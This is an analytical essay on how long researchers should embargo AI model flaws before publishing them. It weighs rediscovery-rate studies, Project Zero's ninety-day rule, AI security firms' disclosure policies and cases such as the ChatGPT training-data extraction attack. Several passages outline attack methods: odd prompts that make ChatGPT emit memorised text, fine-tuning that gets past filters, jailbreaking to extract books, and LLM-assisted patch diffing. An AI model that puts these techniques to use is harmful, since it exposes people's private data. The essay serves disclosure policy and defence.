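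In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus data that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. For a vendor whose chance of finishing is the same every day, that would cut an average wait from 100 days to about 40. The estimate measures the effect of actual publication, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of it. It also comes from ordinary software, where engineers can usually start on a patch as soon as the company makes it a priority.

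A vendor can similarly speed up work on a filter by moving staff onto it. In the illustration, delivering a complete repair on day 30 instead of day 60 cuts the total harm by three quarters, from 24 units to 6, because rediscovery is unlikely in the first weeks.

A scheduled training run is harder to hurry. The vendor has reserved the computers, other teams are waiting for the same model, and testing takes time whatever the date. If pressure brings the new model forward from day 180 to day 170, the total harm falls from 165 units to 150. But the finder may have threatened to publish on day 90, when the vendor can't finish by then. If the finder carries out that threat and users can avoid only half of the harm, the total rises to about 500. The finder could back down, but would be less believable next time. When a flaw needs both a filter and retraining, it makes more sense to set the deadline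 for the filter.

### How often other people find the same flaw

In 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. Herr, Schneier and Morris recount in *Taking Stock* (2017) that OpenSSL's own list credits only the Google researcher, so official records can miss even a famous rediscovery.

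A Harvard paper covers 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. It counts a flaw as rediscovered when two separate parties reported it, which happened for 12.7 percent of the flaws. Within three months of the first report, 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws had been rediscovered.

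The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had arrived at a much lower number a few months earlier. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* uses data on 207 vulnerabilities, and the code for exploiting them, from a private group that had collected them between 2002 and 2016. RAND's researchers chose an interval, such as 90 days, and checked what share of the flaws had become public by the end of it. They removed those flaws, repeated the check for the next interval, and so on, then took the median share, which was 0.87 percent for 90 days and 5.7 percent for a year. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40 percent.

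Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues counted second reports to the vendor, most of which would have stayed private until the patch came out, while RAND counted only flaws that became public. Ablon warned in an interview for CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* that a government or criminal group might have found some of the flaws that had not become public and kept quiet. Such rediscoveries are the most dangerous during an embargo, and neither team could detect them.

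The flaws were different too. RAND's private group, which Ablon treats as a stand-in for a government, collected flaws to use in attacks. Such a group has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. The Harvard data include many flaws that outsiders found with widely available tools, and some that both an outsider and Google's automatic testing system found. RAND's sample was also small. Herr and colleagues calculate that it had full dates for only about 127 flaws, or nine a year.

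*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year. The Harvard team later removed repeat reports from the same person and duplicates that Google's testing system had generated automatically, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

These estimates lead to very different dates. The table uses the earlier values h = 2, H = 10 and a = 0.9, and assumes no filter and no fix before the date shown.

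| Rediscovery rate | Chance within 90 days | Best date to publish |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 0.87 percent | After about 20 years |
| Harvard, Chrome | 9.5 percent | Day 625 |
| Harvard, Android | 20.2 percent | Day 277 |
| Invented example | 50 percent | Day 90 |

Even Android's rate would justify an embargo much longer than ninety days. But the calculation assumes that λ stays constant, and in the Harvard data it appears to fall over time. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, and Android's total levelled off near 22 percent. Perhaps people find the easy flaws quickly and the rest hardly ever. If so, the embargo harm for an Android flaw would level off at about 0.44 units a day and never reach 1, so the finder should wait for the fix. Some of the levelling off is an artefact, though, because people stop reporting a flaw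 once a patch is out.

For jailbreaks, the Harvard figures are probably the better starting point, since many people test the same public product and report what they find. The real rediscovery rate for jailbreaks may well be higher. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding bugs, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 percent of its most severe bugs but 28.1 percent of those one level down. Less severe bugs are often easier to find, and people with no security training can find some jailbreaks. Both studies are from 2017, long before anyone could ask an AI agent to look for flaws.

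### The 2026 case for shorter embargoes

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that a ninety-day embargo depends on four assumptions that AI has made false. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises them: the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, anyone else will need time to find it, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack.

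Anand supports this with cases from 2026. In April, Anand reported a bug that let people complete purchases in an online shop without paying, and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. After the makers of React, a tool for building websites, published security patches, Anand compared the old and new code with a language model's help and had a working attack in 30 minutes. Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in the Linux kernel and agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions. Within hours, other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw, and no distribution had a patch ready.

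Silvanovich makes a similar case for Project Zero's new deadlines. The team now finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it assumes that attackers can find them too. Silvanovich also suggests planning as if an attack exists as soon as a patch comes out, but admits that this is only an approximation. Anthropic previously allowed 90 days for every bug and now allows 30 for bugs at the two highest levels of severity. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) also attributes this change to the greater chance that someone else will find the same bug. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* points out that the new policy does not cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

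Ten reports in six weeks is about one every four days. At that rate, the best date in the illustration is day 3 if users can avoid 90 percent of the harm. But Anand's shop bug was easy to find and exploit, and three striking cases can't show how common such flaws are. The ten earlier finders were also honest enough to report it. Anand replies by asking how many others found it and said nothing.

A higher rediscovery rate alone does not justify early publication. If users can avoid only half of the harm, the embargo harm stays below 2 units a day even when someone rediscovers the flaw on the first day, while publication causes 5. For the 2026 argument to apply there, AI must also raise h, the harm done by people who find the flaw in secret. It may well do so, since more people would find the flaw and could exploit it sooner. If h rises from 2 to 8 while H stays at 10, the best publication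 date is day 127. If rediscovery is also ten times as fast, it is day 13.

Some open-source developers have considered dropping embargoes altogether. Stanley, who helps coordinate security reports for large projects, was "sorely tempted" to assume that anything found with a language model is trivial for others to find. Dahlman replied that it depends on the method, since anyone can run a small model on a desktop computer, but not everyone can afford a search that cost a large company tens of thousands of dollars. Stanley later passed on a similar point from colleagues, that someone with enough time and money can find any vulnerability. Finders can use the effort their discovery took as a rough guide to the rediscovery rate.

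Dahlman also pointed out that AI has reduced the work of finding and reporting flaws more than the work of fixing them. Publishing immediately would interrupt the people writing fixes and slow them down further, so Dahlman would do so only in real emergencies.

### Which parts of the argument apply to hosted models

Anand's point about patches hardly applies to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's own machines. When the vendor retrains the model or its classifier, attackers get no new file to compare with the old one, and users have nothing to install. Attackers may notice that a prompt has stopped working, but only if they were already using something close to it.

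The argument applies in full to open-weight models. Anyone can download the original and corrected versions, ask both the same questions and compare the answers, and an AI agent can do this thousands of times. What they learn will work against copies of the original that people are still running.

The assumption that nobody else has found a jailbreak is weak for any model, because anyone with an account can look for one without the source code. Skilled testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but that does not show how quickly someone else would find the particular one under embargo.

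If a model has many jailbreaks, people may seldom rediscover a particular one, but keeping it secret protects little because attackers can find another. Ablon raises this possibility for ordinary software, where a low rediscovery rate may mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case reporting one adds only modest protection. In the illustration, both h and H should then include only the harm that attackers could not have done some other way. That may be close to nothing for experts, but a published jailbreak may make a large difference to people who can copy one and could never have written one, so the gap between h and H could still be wide.

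The vendor of a hosted model can check whether anyone else is using a reported jailbreak, which makers of ordinary software can rarely do with a reported flaw. An attacker has to send the jailbreak to the vendor's servers to use it, so the vendor can search its logs for the technique where its privacy rules allow. The finder and the vendor can then shorten the embargo if they see signs of misuse, instead of guessing the rediscovery rate on the day of the report. The search will miss an attacker who has developed the technique on an open-weight model but not yet tried it on the hosted one, and it could miss a disguised version.

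The vendor's head start also matters less if a filter is enough. Kim's embargo failed before several separate organisations could prepare the same patch, but the vendor of a hosted model doesn't have to wait for anyone else. If a jailbreak leaks early, the vendor can start blocking the published version within hours or days, or switch off the affected feature. But if only retraining will remove the flaw, a leak in the second month of a six-month repair leaves the vendor with only its filters for four months.

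AI also makes it riskier to reveal that a secret flaw exists. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. Project Zero's notices reveal less, giving the vendor and product but no technical details. An equally brief notice about a language model would give away very little, because attackers already assume that every model has jailbreaks. Mentioning encoded text or a particular language, however, would help them find the flaw.

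## The fixed ninety-day deadline

A fixed deadline is the same for every flaw, however long the repair takes. Project Zero has defended this kind of rule for more than a decade. Its case comes down to four claims:

1. Vendors put off repairs if they have no deadline.
2. Ninety days is enough to fix nearly every flaw.
3. After ninety days, publishing does more good than harm, even without a fix.
4. One rule for every vendor is fairer than bargaining over each flaw, and easier to enforce.

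All four claims come from experience with ordinary software. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company, it called ninety days a "middle-of-the-road" choice that suited the industry at the time. Researchers have since used the same period for language models, and the best-known case concerns training data that ChatGPT had memorised.

### ChatGPT's training data, July to November 2023

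On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, while working on an unrelated paper, noticed that some nonsensical requests made ChatGPT stop responding normally and produce text that had nothing to do with the request. On 31 July Nasr's team found that some of this text matched documents in a public collection of training data word for word. The team sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, ninety days later.

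In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report using $200 worth of queries to recover more than 10,000 different passages of training data from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team put together nine terabytes of text from the public web and searched it for the model's output. A passage counted only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, appeared there verbatim. The longest was over 4,000 characters. The team estimated that a better-funded attacker might extract about a gigabyte of memorised text from the model.

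The passages included computer code, paragraphs from novels, whole poems and personal information about dozens of people. The team checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised phone numbers, addresses or other personal details in 16.9 percent of them.

OpenAI responded by filtering prompts like those reported. A 404 Media reporter tried the attack when the paper came out, and ChatGPT refused the request (*Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*). It isn't clear how much of the ninety days OpenAI needed. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account of related research at the file-storage company Dropbox, says in one place that the filtering had begun by the time the paper came out and in another that it began afterwards.

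### Why the filter was not a full fix

Nasr's team distinguished the exploit, a particular way of prompting ChatGPT, from the underlying vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised its training data and could be made to repeat it. OpenAI could stop the exploit with a filter or by training the model to refuse such requests. Either would be an interim mitigation, because the data would stay in the weights and a quite different prompt might bring it out.

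The team also had evidence that fine-tuning hides memorised text without removing it. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, and it continued with the right 50 tokens for only 3.5 percent of them. A related OpenAI model without the chatbot training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did so for 75 percent. The two models had probably been fine-tuned differently, yet they had memorised the same passages, so the text most likely came from the much longer training before fine-tuning. A tester using ordinary prompts would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised very little.

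In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood found a variation that got past OpenAI's filter and extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. They reported it on 24 January. OpenAI asked for ninety days, but it was blocking the variation by 29 January and let Dropbox publish on 19 March.

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) presented an expanded version of the ChatGPT paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, at a conference. They report that OpenAI had patched the original attack but that the general problem remained. They now counted 27,171 passages from the same $200 of queries. They had also found a second attack, which used the service that lets OpenAI's customers fine-tune its models. For a few dollars, they could train gpt-3.5-turbo to stop acting as a chatbot and continue whatever text it received. The fine-tuned model correctly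 continued more than 75 percent of a set of passages that they had extracted with the first attack and kept out of the fine-tuning, so the filter on prompts had not removed the model's ability to reproduce them. The method worked on GPT-4 too, and the team thought OpenAI would find it hard to block without major changes to the service. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro leaked much less. A version of the first attack, costing $113, recovered text from 23 documents.

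Memorisation persisted in models from 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after jailbreaking it. Without a jailbreak, they recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered only 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. These were the best results for a very famous book, and most of the team's experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less.

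Some later claims go beyond their evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure counted matches of only five words, while researchers normally require about 37. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which could have revealed some of the wording. Cooper, who worked on both the ChatGPT and the Harry Potter research, still finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose huge amounts of memorised text in leading models.

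Ahmed and colleagues also used a ninety-day embargo, so there are three disclosures of memorised data to compare.

| Finders | Reported | Published | What the vendors had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | OpenAI filtered the reported prompts at about the time of publication |
| Breitenbach and Wood | 24 January 2024 | 19 March 2024 | OpenAI extended the filter within five days |
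| Ahmed and colleagues | 9 September 2025 | January 2026 | The method still worked on some systems on 9 December |

None of the three accounts mentions a vendor removing the data from a model's weights. Anthropic had taken Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of its chat interface by 29 November 2025, but Ahmed and colleagues do not say that their report was the reason.

### Do vendors delay without a deadline?

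Project Zero found that vendors of ordinary software often delayed fixes when its researchers let them choose the disclosure date. The ChatGPT case is weaker evidence for a fixed deadline. By the end of the ninety days there was a mitigation and a public warning, but no full fix, and OpenAI might have built the filter without a deadline. OpenAI blocked Dropbox's variation in five days, though it had asked for ninety. But the first paper had already made the problem public and OpenAI had a filter it could extend, so the second repair was easier and perhaps more urgent.

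A vendor waiting for its next training run may not be stalling, and pressure from a deadline may pull its staff away from more important work. Some vendors that Silvanovich consulted for Project Zero's 2026 policy worried that a very strict deadline would put the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones from elsewhere. At an AI company, staff who could be cleaning the training data for the next model might instead spend the ninety days improving a filter for the current one.

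A deadline can still make the vendor decide early what to do. Project Zero publishes the details of a bug immediately if the vendor says it won't fix it, which gives vendors a reason to assess reports carefully. That pressure would be useful for memorised data, because a vendor that misses the start of one training run, as OpenAI did with its goblin problem, may have to wait for the next. Ninety days is long enough to get a commitment, even if the repair takes much longer.

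### Is ninety days enough?

Ninety days was nearly always enough time to fix ordinary software. Willis (2020) reported that vendors had fixed 97.7 percent of Project Zero's bugs by the deadline. This high rate made a strict deadline practical, since the team seldom had to publish an unfixed flaw.

For memorised data, ninety days is too long a deadline for extending a filter, which took OpenAI at most five days, and too short for training a new model, which can take many months. Even a new model may not fix the problem. Nasr and colleagues compared open models trained with and without duplicate documents in their data, because models are more likely to memorise text they see many times. Removing duplicates with the fairly coarse method the models' developers had used only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text.

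A supporter of the fixed deadline could answer that the filter is the fix that matters. Project Zero's new policy makes this easier to argue because the publication date no longer depends on whether a bug is fixed. The team will still track fixes, but it can describe how users are protected without having to decide whether the protection counts as one. That would suit hosted models, where outsiders can rarely tell whether a flaw has been fixed. But the 97.7 percent figure is for repaired software, so it is weak evidence of how well filters keep working.

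Willis worried in 2020 that a policy aimed at fast patches would encourage vendors to go on "papering over the cracks" instead of fixing the root cause. Project Zero therefore tried keeping the details secret for the full ninety days even when a vendor patched early, to give the vendor time to look for variants of the flaw. More time helps only if the vendor spends it on the root cause. OpenAI also had the full ninety days, and Dropbox got past its first filter about six weeks after they ended.

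The other answer is to make exceptions for slow repairs. Google Project Zero has done so for hardware. Besides Spectre and Meltdown, it lists embargoes of 136 to 174 days for four flaws in Exynos modems, the chips that connect some phones to the mobile network. Silvanovich expects to allow more exceptions in future, though rarely. Retraining looks like a similar case, but memorised data would need an exception nearly every time, so the finder would in effect be using a different rule.

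### Does publishing do more good than harm?

Project Zero argues that publishing a small number of unpatched bugs makes little difference to attackers in the short term, partly because a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline and leaves them little time to use the published details. When the fix requires retraining a model, attackers may have months to use them.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless thought it was safe to publish. OpenAI had had ninety days to act, and the attack had failed on every other company's production model they tried. Several other researchers had found the same behavior in early August, and at least one had posted about it, without realizing that the text came from the training data. The team also wanted to warn developers not to use language models for anything privacy-sensitive without extreme safeguards.

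The second of those reasons did not last, since related attacks soon worked on GPT-4 and, to a small extent, on Gemini. Dropbox had independently come across similar behavior in April 2023 and described it publicly that summer, but its researchers thought the model was making things up. So when the embargo began on 30 August, people could already read about prompts that made ChatGPT misbehave in this way. The remaining secret was that the output contained real people's phone numbers. That was worth keeping quiet for a while, because an attacker who thought the output was gibberish had no reason to collect it.

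The harm from publishing was probably small. A filter blocked the exact prompt printed in the paper. The team confirmed passages by finding them on the public web, so everything it confirmed was already public. A search engine would have been a better way to find a particular person's phone number. These points are only partly reassuring, because the model may have produced private text that the team could not match.

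The benefit is harder to measure, but the warning reached people who could use it. A hospital or law firm about to train a model on its own files could change its plans, though someone whose phone number was already in ChatGPT's weights could do very little.

### Is one rule for everyone fairer?

Willis called the ninety-day rule "simple, consistent and fair", and Project Zero applies it to Google's products as well as everyone else's. That helped in the ChatGPT case, where seven of the paper's ten authors listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI. If they had chosen an early date themselves, it could have looked like an attack on OpenAI. They largely avoided that suspicion by following a published standard.

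A common date also makes sense when one method works on several companies' models. Ahmed and colleagues could not have given Google an extra three months without either making the other vendors' users wait longer for publication or publishing a technique that still worked on Gemini. They also did not need anyone's agreement. The ninety days ran for all four companies, though they report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the disclosure and do not mention a reply from xAI.

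Negotiation also takes time. Project Zero now reports so many bugs that Silvanovich calls the parts of the old policy that required negotiation increasingly "unmanageable" and wants a rule both sides can automate. Silvanovich also rejects setting different deadlines by severity, because severity affects how much damage a bug does, not how likely attackers are to find it. The calculation in the previous section partly supports this, because doubling the harm both before and after publication leaves the best date unchanged. But a uniform rule also ignores how well users can protect themselves, which matters a great deal.

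The same deadline can also be harder on some developers than on others. Nasr and colleagues shared their findings with the developers of open models such as LLaMA and Falcon, which had also memorised training data. OpenAI could put a filter in front of ChatGPT, but those developers could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. Refusing them more time may be fair to them, since they arguably knew this when they released the weights and chose a product that is hard to repair. But the people whose details are in the training data had no say in the release.

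### The same flaw with medical records

Suppose a vendor trains a hosted model on the records of 40,000 hospital patients, none of which have been public. (Nasr, Rando and colleagues list medical records among the sensitive data that developers increasingly use.) A researcher finds that certain prompts make the model output the records. No filter works, because the prompts can take too many forms and the model can reword or encode the records. The vendor says that training a replacement without the records will take 180 days. Should the researcher publish the technique on day 90?

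Ninety days is clearly too short to fix a flaw by retraining, but that alone does not rule out a fixed deadline. Project Zero has published unpatched flaws before and believes its policy was right. The vendor may still need pressure, perhaps more than usual because retraining is expensive, and a uniform rule is as easy to enforce as it is for ordinary software flaws.

The argument for the deadline fails at the claim that publishing after ninety days does more good than harm. Patients cannot change their diagnoses as they could a phone number, so a warning barely protects them, while the published technique lets many more people read their records. Using the invented numbers from the previous section, and assuming patients cannot avoid any of the harm, publishing on day 90 leads to about 950 units of harm by day 180, compared with 165 from waiting for the new model.

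A defender of the deadline could point out that the vendor can also switch the model off. Anthropic did that with Fable 5 within hours when the US government left it no practical alternative. If the threat of publication makes the vendor withdraw the model by day 90, the harm stops at about 50 units, and the researcher can publish fairly safely. This is a good argument for threatening to publish. But if the vendor keeps the model running anyway, publishing would mean exposing the patients in order to punish the company.

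The researcher has other ways to apply pressure. On the first day, the researcher can privately tell the hospital and the privacy regulator, both of which can demand that the vendor withdraw the model. A public notice giving only the vendor, the product and the dates, like the ones Willis introduced at Project Zero, would add some pressure. It would not mention medical records, because that would send people looking for them. The researcher could then keep ninety days, or far fewer, as the deadline for switching the model off, and withhold the technique until the model is off or its replacement is running. If the vendor had released the weights, this would not work, because the old model would still be on other people's computers and the technique would never be safe to publish.

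## Deadlines that can be extended

An extendable deadline is a set date that the vendor can get moved. How strict it is depends on who grants the extra time, what the vendor has to show to get it, how long each extension lasts, and how late publication can finally be. Project Zero specified all four in its old grace period, giving a vendor 14 more days, and very rarely longer, if the vendor committed to releasing the patch in that time.

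Such a rule suits a patch that is almost finished. But a vendor that has to retrain a model needs months, and has to ask for them before it can show much progress.

### Mindgard's terms for retraining

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, accepts in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that some AI flaws can be fixed at the root only by fine-tuning or retraining, which can take a lot of time and computing power. It will take this into account when a vendor asks for an extension, provided the vendor protects users in the meantime, for example with filters. Extensions generally last up to 30 days. Mindgard decides each case itself and may renew an extension if the vendor keeps making progress. It sets no limit on the number of renewals and no final date.

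A filter or a rewritten system prompt may also be enough to close the case, because Mindgard judges a repair by how well it holds up, whatever the method. Mindgard may not accept a fix that can be bypassed by simply rewording the attack, but it doesn't specify how well a fix must hold up. Extra time for retraining therefore matters mainly when a filter can protect users for a few months but isn't good enough to close the case.

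It is also unclear what a vendor could show as progress midway through retraining. Mindgard's examples of progress are a patch ready to test and a coordinated rollout plan. Two months into a six-month repair, the vendor probably has neither. It can point to its filter, but a working filter is not evidence that anyone is retraining the model.

Mindgard's policy is inconsistent about which deadline can be extended. One passage sets a 90-day deadline, counted from Mindgard's first attempts to make contact. Under the detailed timeline, Mindgard will publish 30 days after its first report, with enough technical detail to demonstrate the flaw. The two deadlines would be consistent if the 30 days applied only to vendors who never reply, but the policy doesn't include that condition. A vendor that hears from Mindgard should ask which deadline applies.

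### What other researchers allow

The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, another AI security company, allows vendors 60 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 in special circumstances, such as when a vendor that has kept in touch is about to release a patch. If a fix isn't reasonably likely in time, the vendor must post a public advisory listing possible mitigations. HiddenLayer may then share details of the flaw to help others defend themselves.

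The 60 days start when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or hears of it, so any time it spends writing the report leaves the vendor less time. For flaws in its own products, HiddenLayer asks researchers for at least 90 days' notice, which is the longest it normally gives other vendors.

SplxAI's *Responsible disclosure policy* sets a 90-day deadline. The company, which also works on AI security, may extend it if the vendor needs longer, but only while the vendor communicates well and is actively working on the problem. The policy doesn't specify or limit the length of an extension. SplxAI publishes its full report as soon as the vendor releases a fix. If a filter counted as a fix, attackers could read about the technique the day the filter went live, before anyone knew how well the filter worked.

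0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in generative AI, has separate rules for applications and models. Under terms last updated on 2 October 2026, the vendor of an application gets up to 120 days. The terms set no fixed period for flaws in models. 0DIN publishes a model flaw once it decides, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. In effect, the flaw stays secret until somebody fixes it, and the vendor doesn't have to request an extension.

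Policies for ordinary software vary just as much. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days and allows no extensions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers 14 extra days to vendors who are making progress, and allows more when a repair is exceptionally complex. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline for flaws the company finds in other companies' software, and OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before disclosing them.

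### Six months of retraining under each policy

Suppose a researcher finds and reports a model flaw on 1 January 2027. The vendor replies at once and within two weeks adds a filter that stops most attacks. It says a retrained model will be ready on 30 June, 180 days after the report. The table shows how each policy would apply to this flaw, assuming Mindgard grants the full 30 days every time.

| Policy | First deadline | Latest date with extensions | Protection at that date |
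|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, 90-day passage | 1 April | 30 June, after three extensions | Retrained model |
| Mindgard, 30-day passage | 31 January | 30 June, after five extensions | Retrained model |
| HiddenLayer | 2 March | 1 April | Filter and public advisory |
| SplxAI | 1 April | No stated limit | Depends on the extension |
| 0DIN | None | When 0DIN considers the flaw mitigated | Whatever 0DIN accepts |
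| VulnCheck | 1 May | 1 May | Filter |

If the training run slips by a week, Mindgard's vendor needs another extension, which could last until 30 July. HiddenLayer's vendor might not get even a first extension, because on 2 March it is still far from releasing a new model. Its customers could read about the flaw four months before the repair arrives.

### What a finder learns by waiting

When reporting a flaw, the finder can't know how well a filter will work against variants, how long the full fix will take or whether anyone else has the technique. Much of this becomes clearer within a few weeks. With an extendable deadline, the finder can start with enough time for a filter and extend it if the flaw turns out to need longer.

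CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists several reasons to delay publication. The vendor may still be making progress in good faith, the flaw may affect safety-critical systems, or someone may discover late that other products depend on the faulty part. The last could easily happen with a model, because a vendor that finds planted text in one model's training data may learn weeks later that two of its other models were trained on the same text.

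A long repair does not by itself justify extending the deadline if users could easily avoid the flaw once they knew about it. Mindgard's condition about filters is sensible because it reduces the harm until the repair is finished.

### When the vendor may be bluffing

A vendor can call any slow repair "retraining". Outsiders can't see the vendor's training schedule, which it has ordinary commercial reasons to keep secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, in FAR.AI's experience, leading vendors decide on their own when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

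Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found two that excluded certain flaws on the grounds that they can't be patched. OpenAI wrote that they "cannot be fixed directly". That can be true of jailbreaks as a class, but it also makes it easy for a vendor to put off a repair it could make in days with a new classifier.

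We can use the earlier numbers to work out how suspicious a finder needs to be before refusing an extension. Suppose that on day 90 a vendor asks to extend the embargo to day 180. An honest vendor will have a retrained model ready by then, while a bluffing vendor will do nothing until the finder publishes and will then fix the flaw in 30 days. If users can avoid half of the harm after a warning, the totals are as follows.

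| | Publish on day 90 | Extend to day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest vendor | 500 | 165 |
| Bluffing vendor | 200 | 315 |

Extending the deadline prevents 335 units of harm if the vendor is honest and adds 115 if it is bluffing, so the finder should agree unless they are more than about 74 percent sure the vendor is bluffing. If users can avoid 90 percent of the harm, extending is worse in both cases, by 25 units with an honest vendor and 115 with a bluffing one. The finder should therefore consider what users could do before considering whether the vendor is sincere.

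This covers only a single request. As CERT/CC points out, finders and vendors deal with each other repeatedly and share what they learn, so a finder who believes every claim about retraining can expect more such claims.

### Asking for evidence

A vendor that is really retraining a model could show evidence of its progress at each stage. In the first month, it could explain in writing which data or reward caused the flaw and name the training run that will correct it. If the diagnosis comes late, the vendor may miss the start of that run, as OpenAI did with its goblin flaw. Later, the vendor could test a partly trained model against the reported attack and variants the finder chose. Near the end, it could let the finder try the new model with the filters switched off, to check that the weights themselves had changed.

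Vendors will be reluctant to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. CERT/CC recommends asking a neutral third party for advice when a disclosure departs from its planned date. In this case, a neutral coordinator could review the training schedule in confidence and tell the finder only whether the vendor's date is believable. The coordinator would need staff who can judge a training plan, which takes different skills from judging a software patch.

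In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that could bring in a coordinator from the start by sending one report to several developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI failures. Before building it, they compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about whether the finder had already published or was about to. Anyone using another form should write the deadline, and the conditions for extending it, into the report itself.

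Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and have an independent body publish how long each model's flaws took to fix. If a vendor told the finder of a flaw that a repair would take six months, the finder could then check how long that vendor's earlier repairs had taken.

### Setting a hard limit

A finder with a written deadline may still publish late, as Mindgard did with a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. On Windows, Cursor would automatically run a malicious program planted in a project folder. This was an ordinary software flaw, so fixing it didn't require retraining. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the company reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and published it on 14 July 2026, 211 days later.

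Cursor's head of security replied in January, but Mindgard's requests for updates in February, March and April went unanswered. If the current policy already applied then, the 90-day deadline was 15 March. Mindgard describes no later progress that would have justified an extension.

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor says it had decided that the flaw was outside its reward programme, partly because customers choose which folders to open, but admits that it did not get back to Mindgard in good time. It released a fix in August, within seven weeks of publication of the flaw. The timing suggests that publication led to the fix, though one case can't prove it. The long silence left users exposed when they could have protected themselves much earlier by opening unfamiliar projects only on an isolated machine.

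A hard limit would have bound Mindgard as well as Cursor. For a flaw that needs retraining, the finder could set the limit when granting the first extension, at one month after the vendor's own date. In the example above, that would be 30 July. The vendor might exaggerate to get more time, but it would have to put a date in writing, and the finder could hold it to that date.

The limit should not restart if the new model has the same flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company TrendAI, acquires flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, and it treats failed patches similarly. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 120 days for a first repair, but 30 to 90 days to replace a faulty one.

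If the flaw is still there when the hard limit arrives, the finder faces the same choice as under a fixed deadline. Publishing the technique for extracting hospital records would be as harmful on day 210 as on day 90. A hard limit is easier to defend if the finder then discloses only that the flaw exists and leaves the working details for later.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

The least a finder can publish is a notice that the vendor has an unfixed flaw. Google Project Zero already did this within about a week of each report, and its *Reporting Transparency 2025* included a column showing whether the vendor had asked for a grace period. That column would be useful for flaws that need retraining. If a notice gave the report date, the current deadline and the number of extensions so far, customers could see that a vendor was on its fourth extension and ask it to explain why.

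CERT/CC advises against this kind of announcement ("Don't tease") because, in its experience, a skilled person who knows that some feature of a product has a flaw can often find it. Google Project Zero disagrees, arguing that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that there is one in, say, Android's media server.

Mindgard's *Disclosures* lists flaws still under embargo as "Upcoming", and many of their titles name both the affected component and the kind of bug. These titles reveal more than a notice that names only the vendor and product, and they are much closer to what CERT/CC warns about.

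A notice that brief mostly puts pressure on the vendor, and users can't learn from it what to switch off. The pressure may not last. If every leading model has several unresolved jailbreak reports at any time, customers will soon stop reading the notices.

### Publishing without the working details

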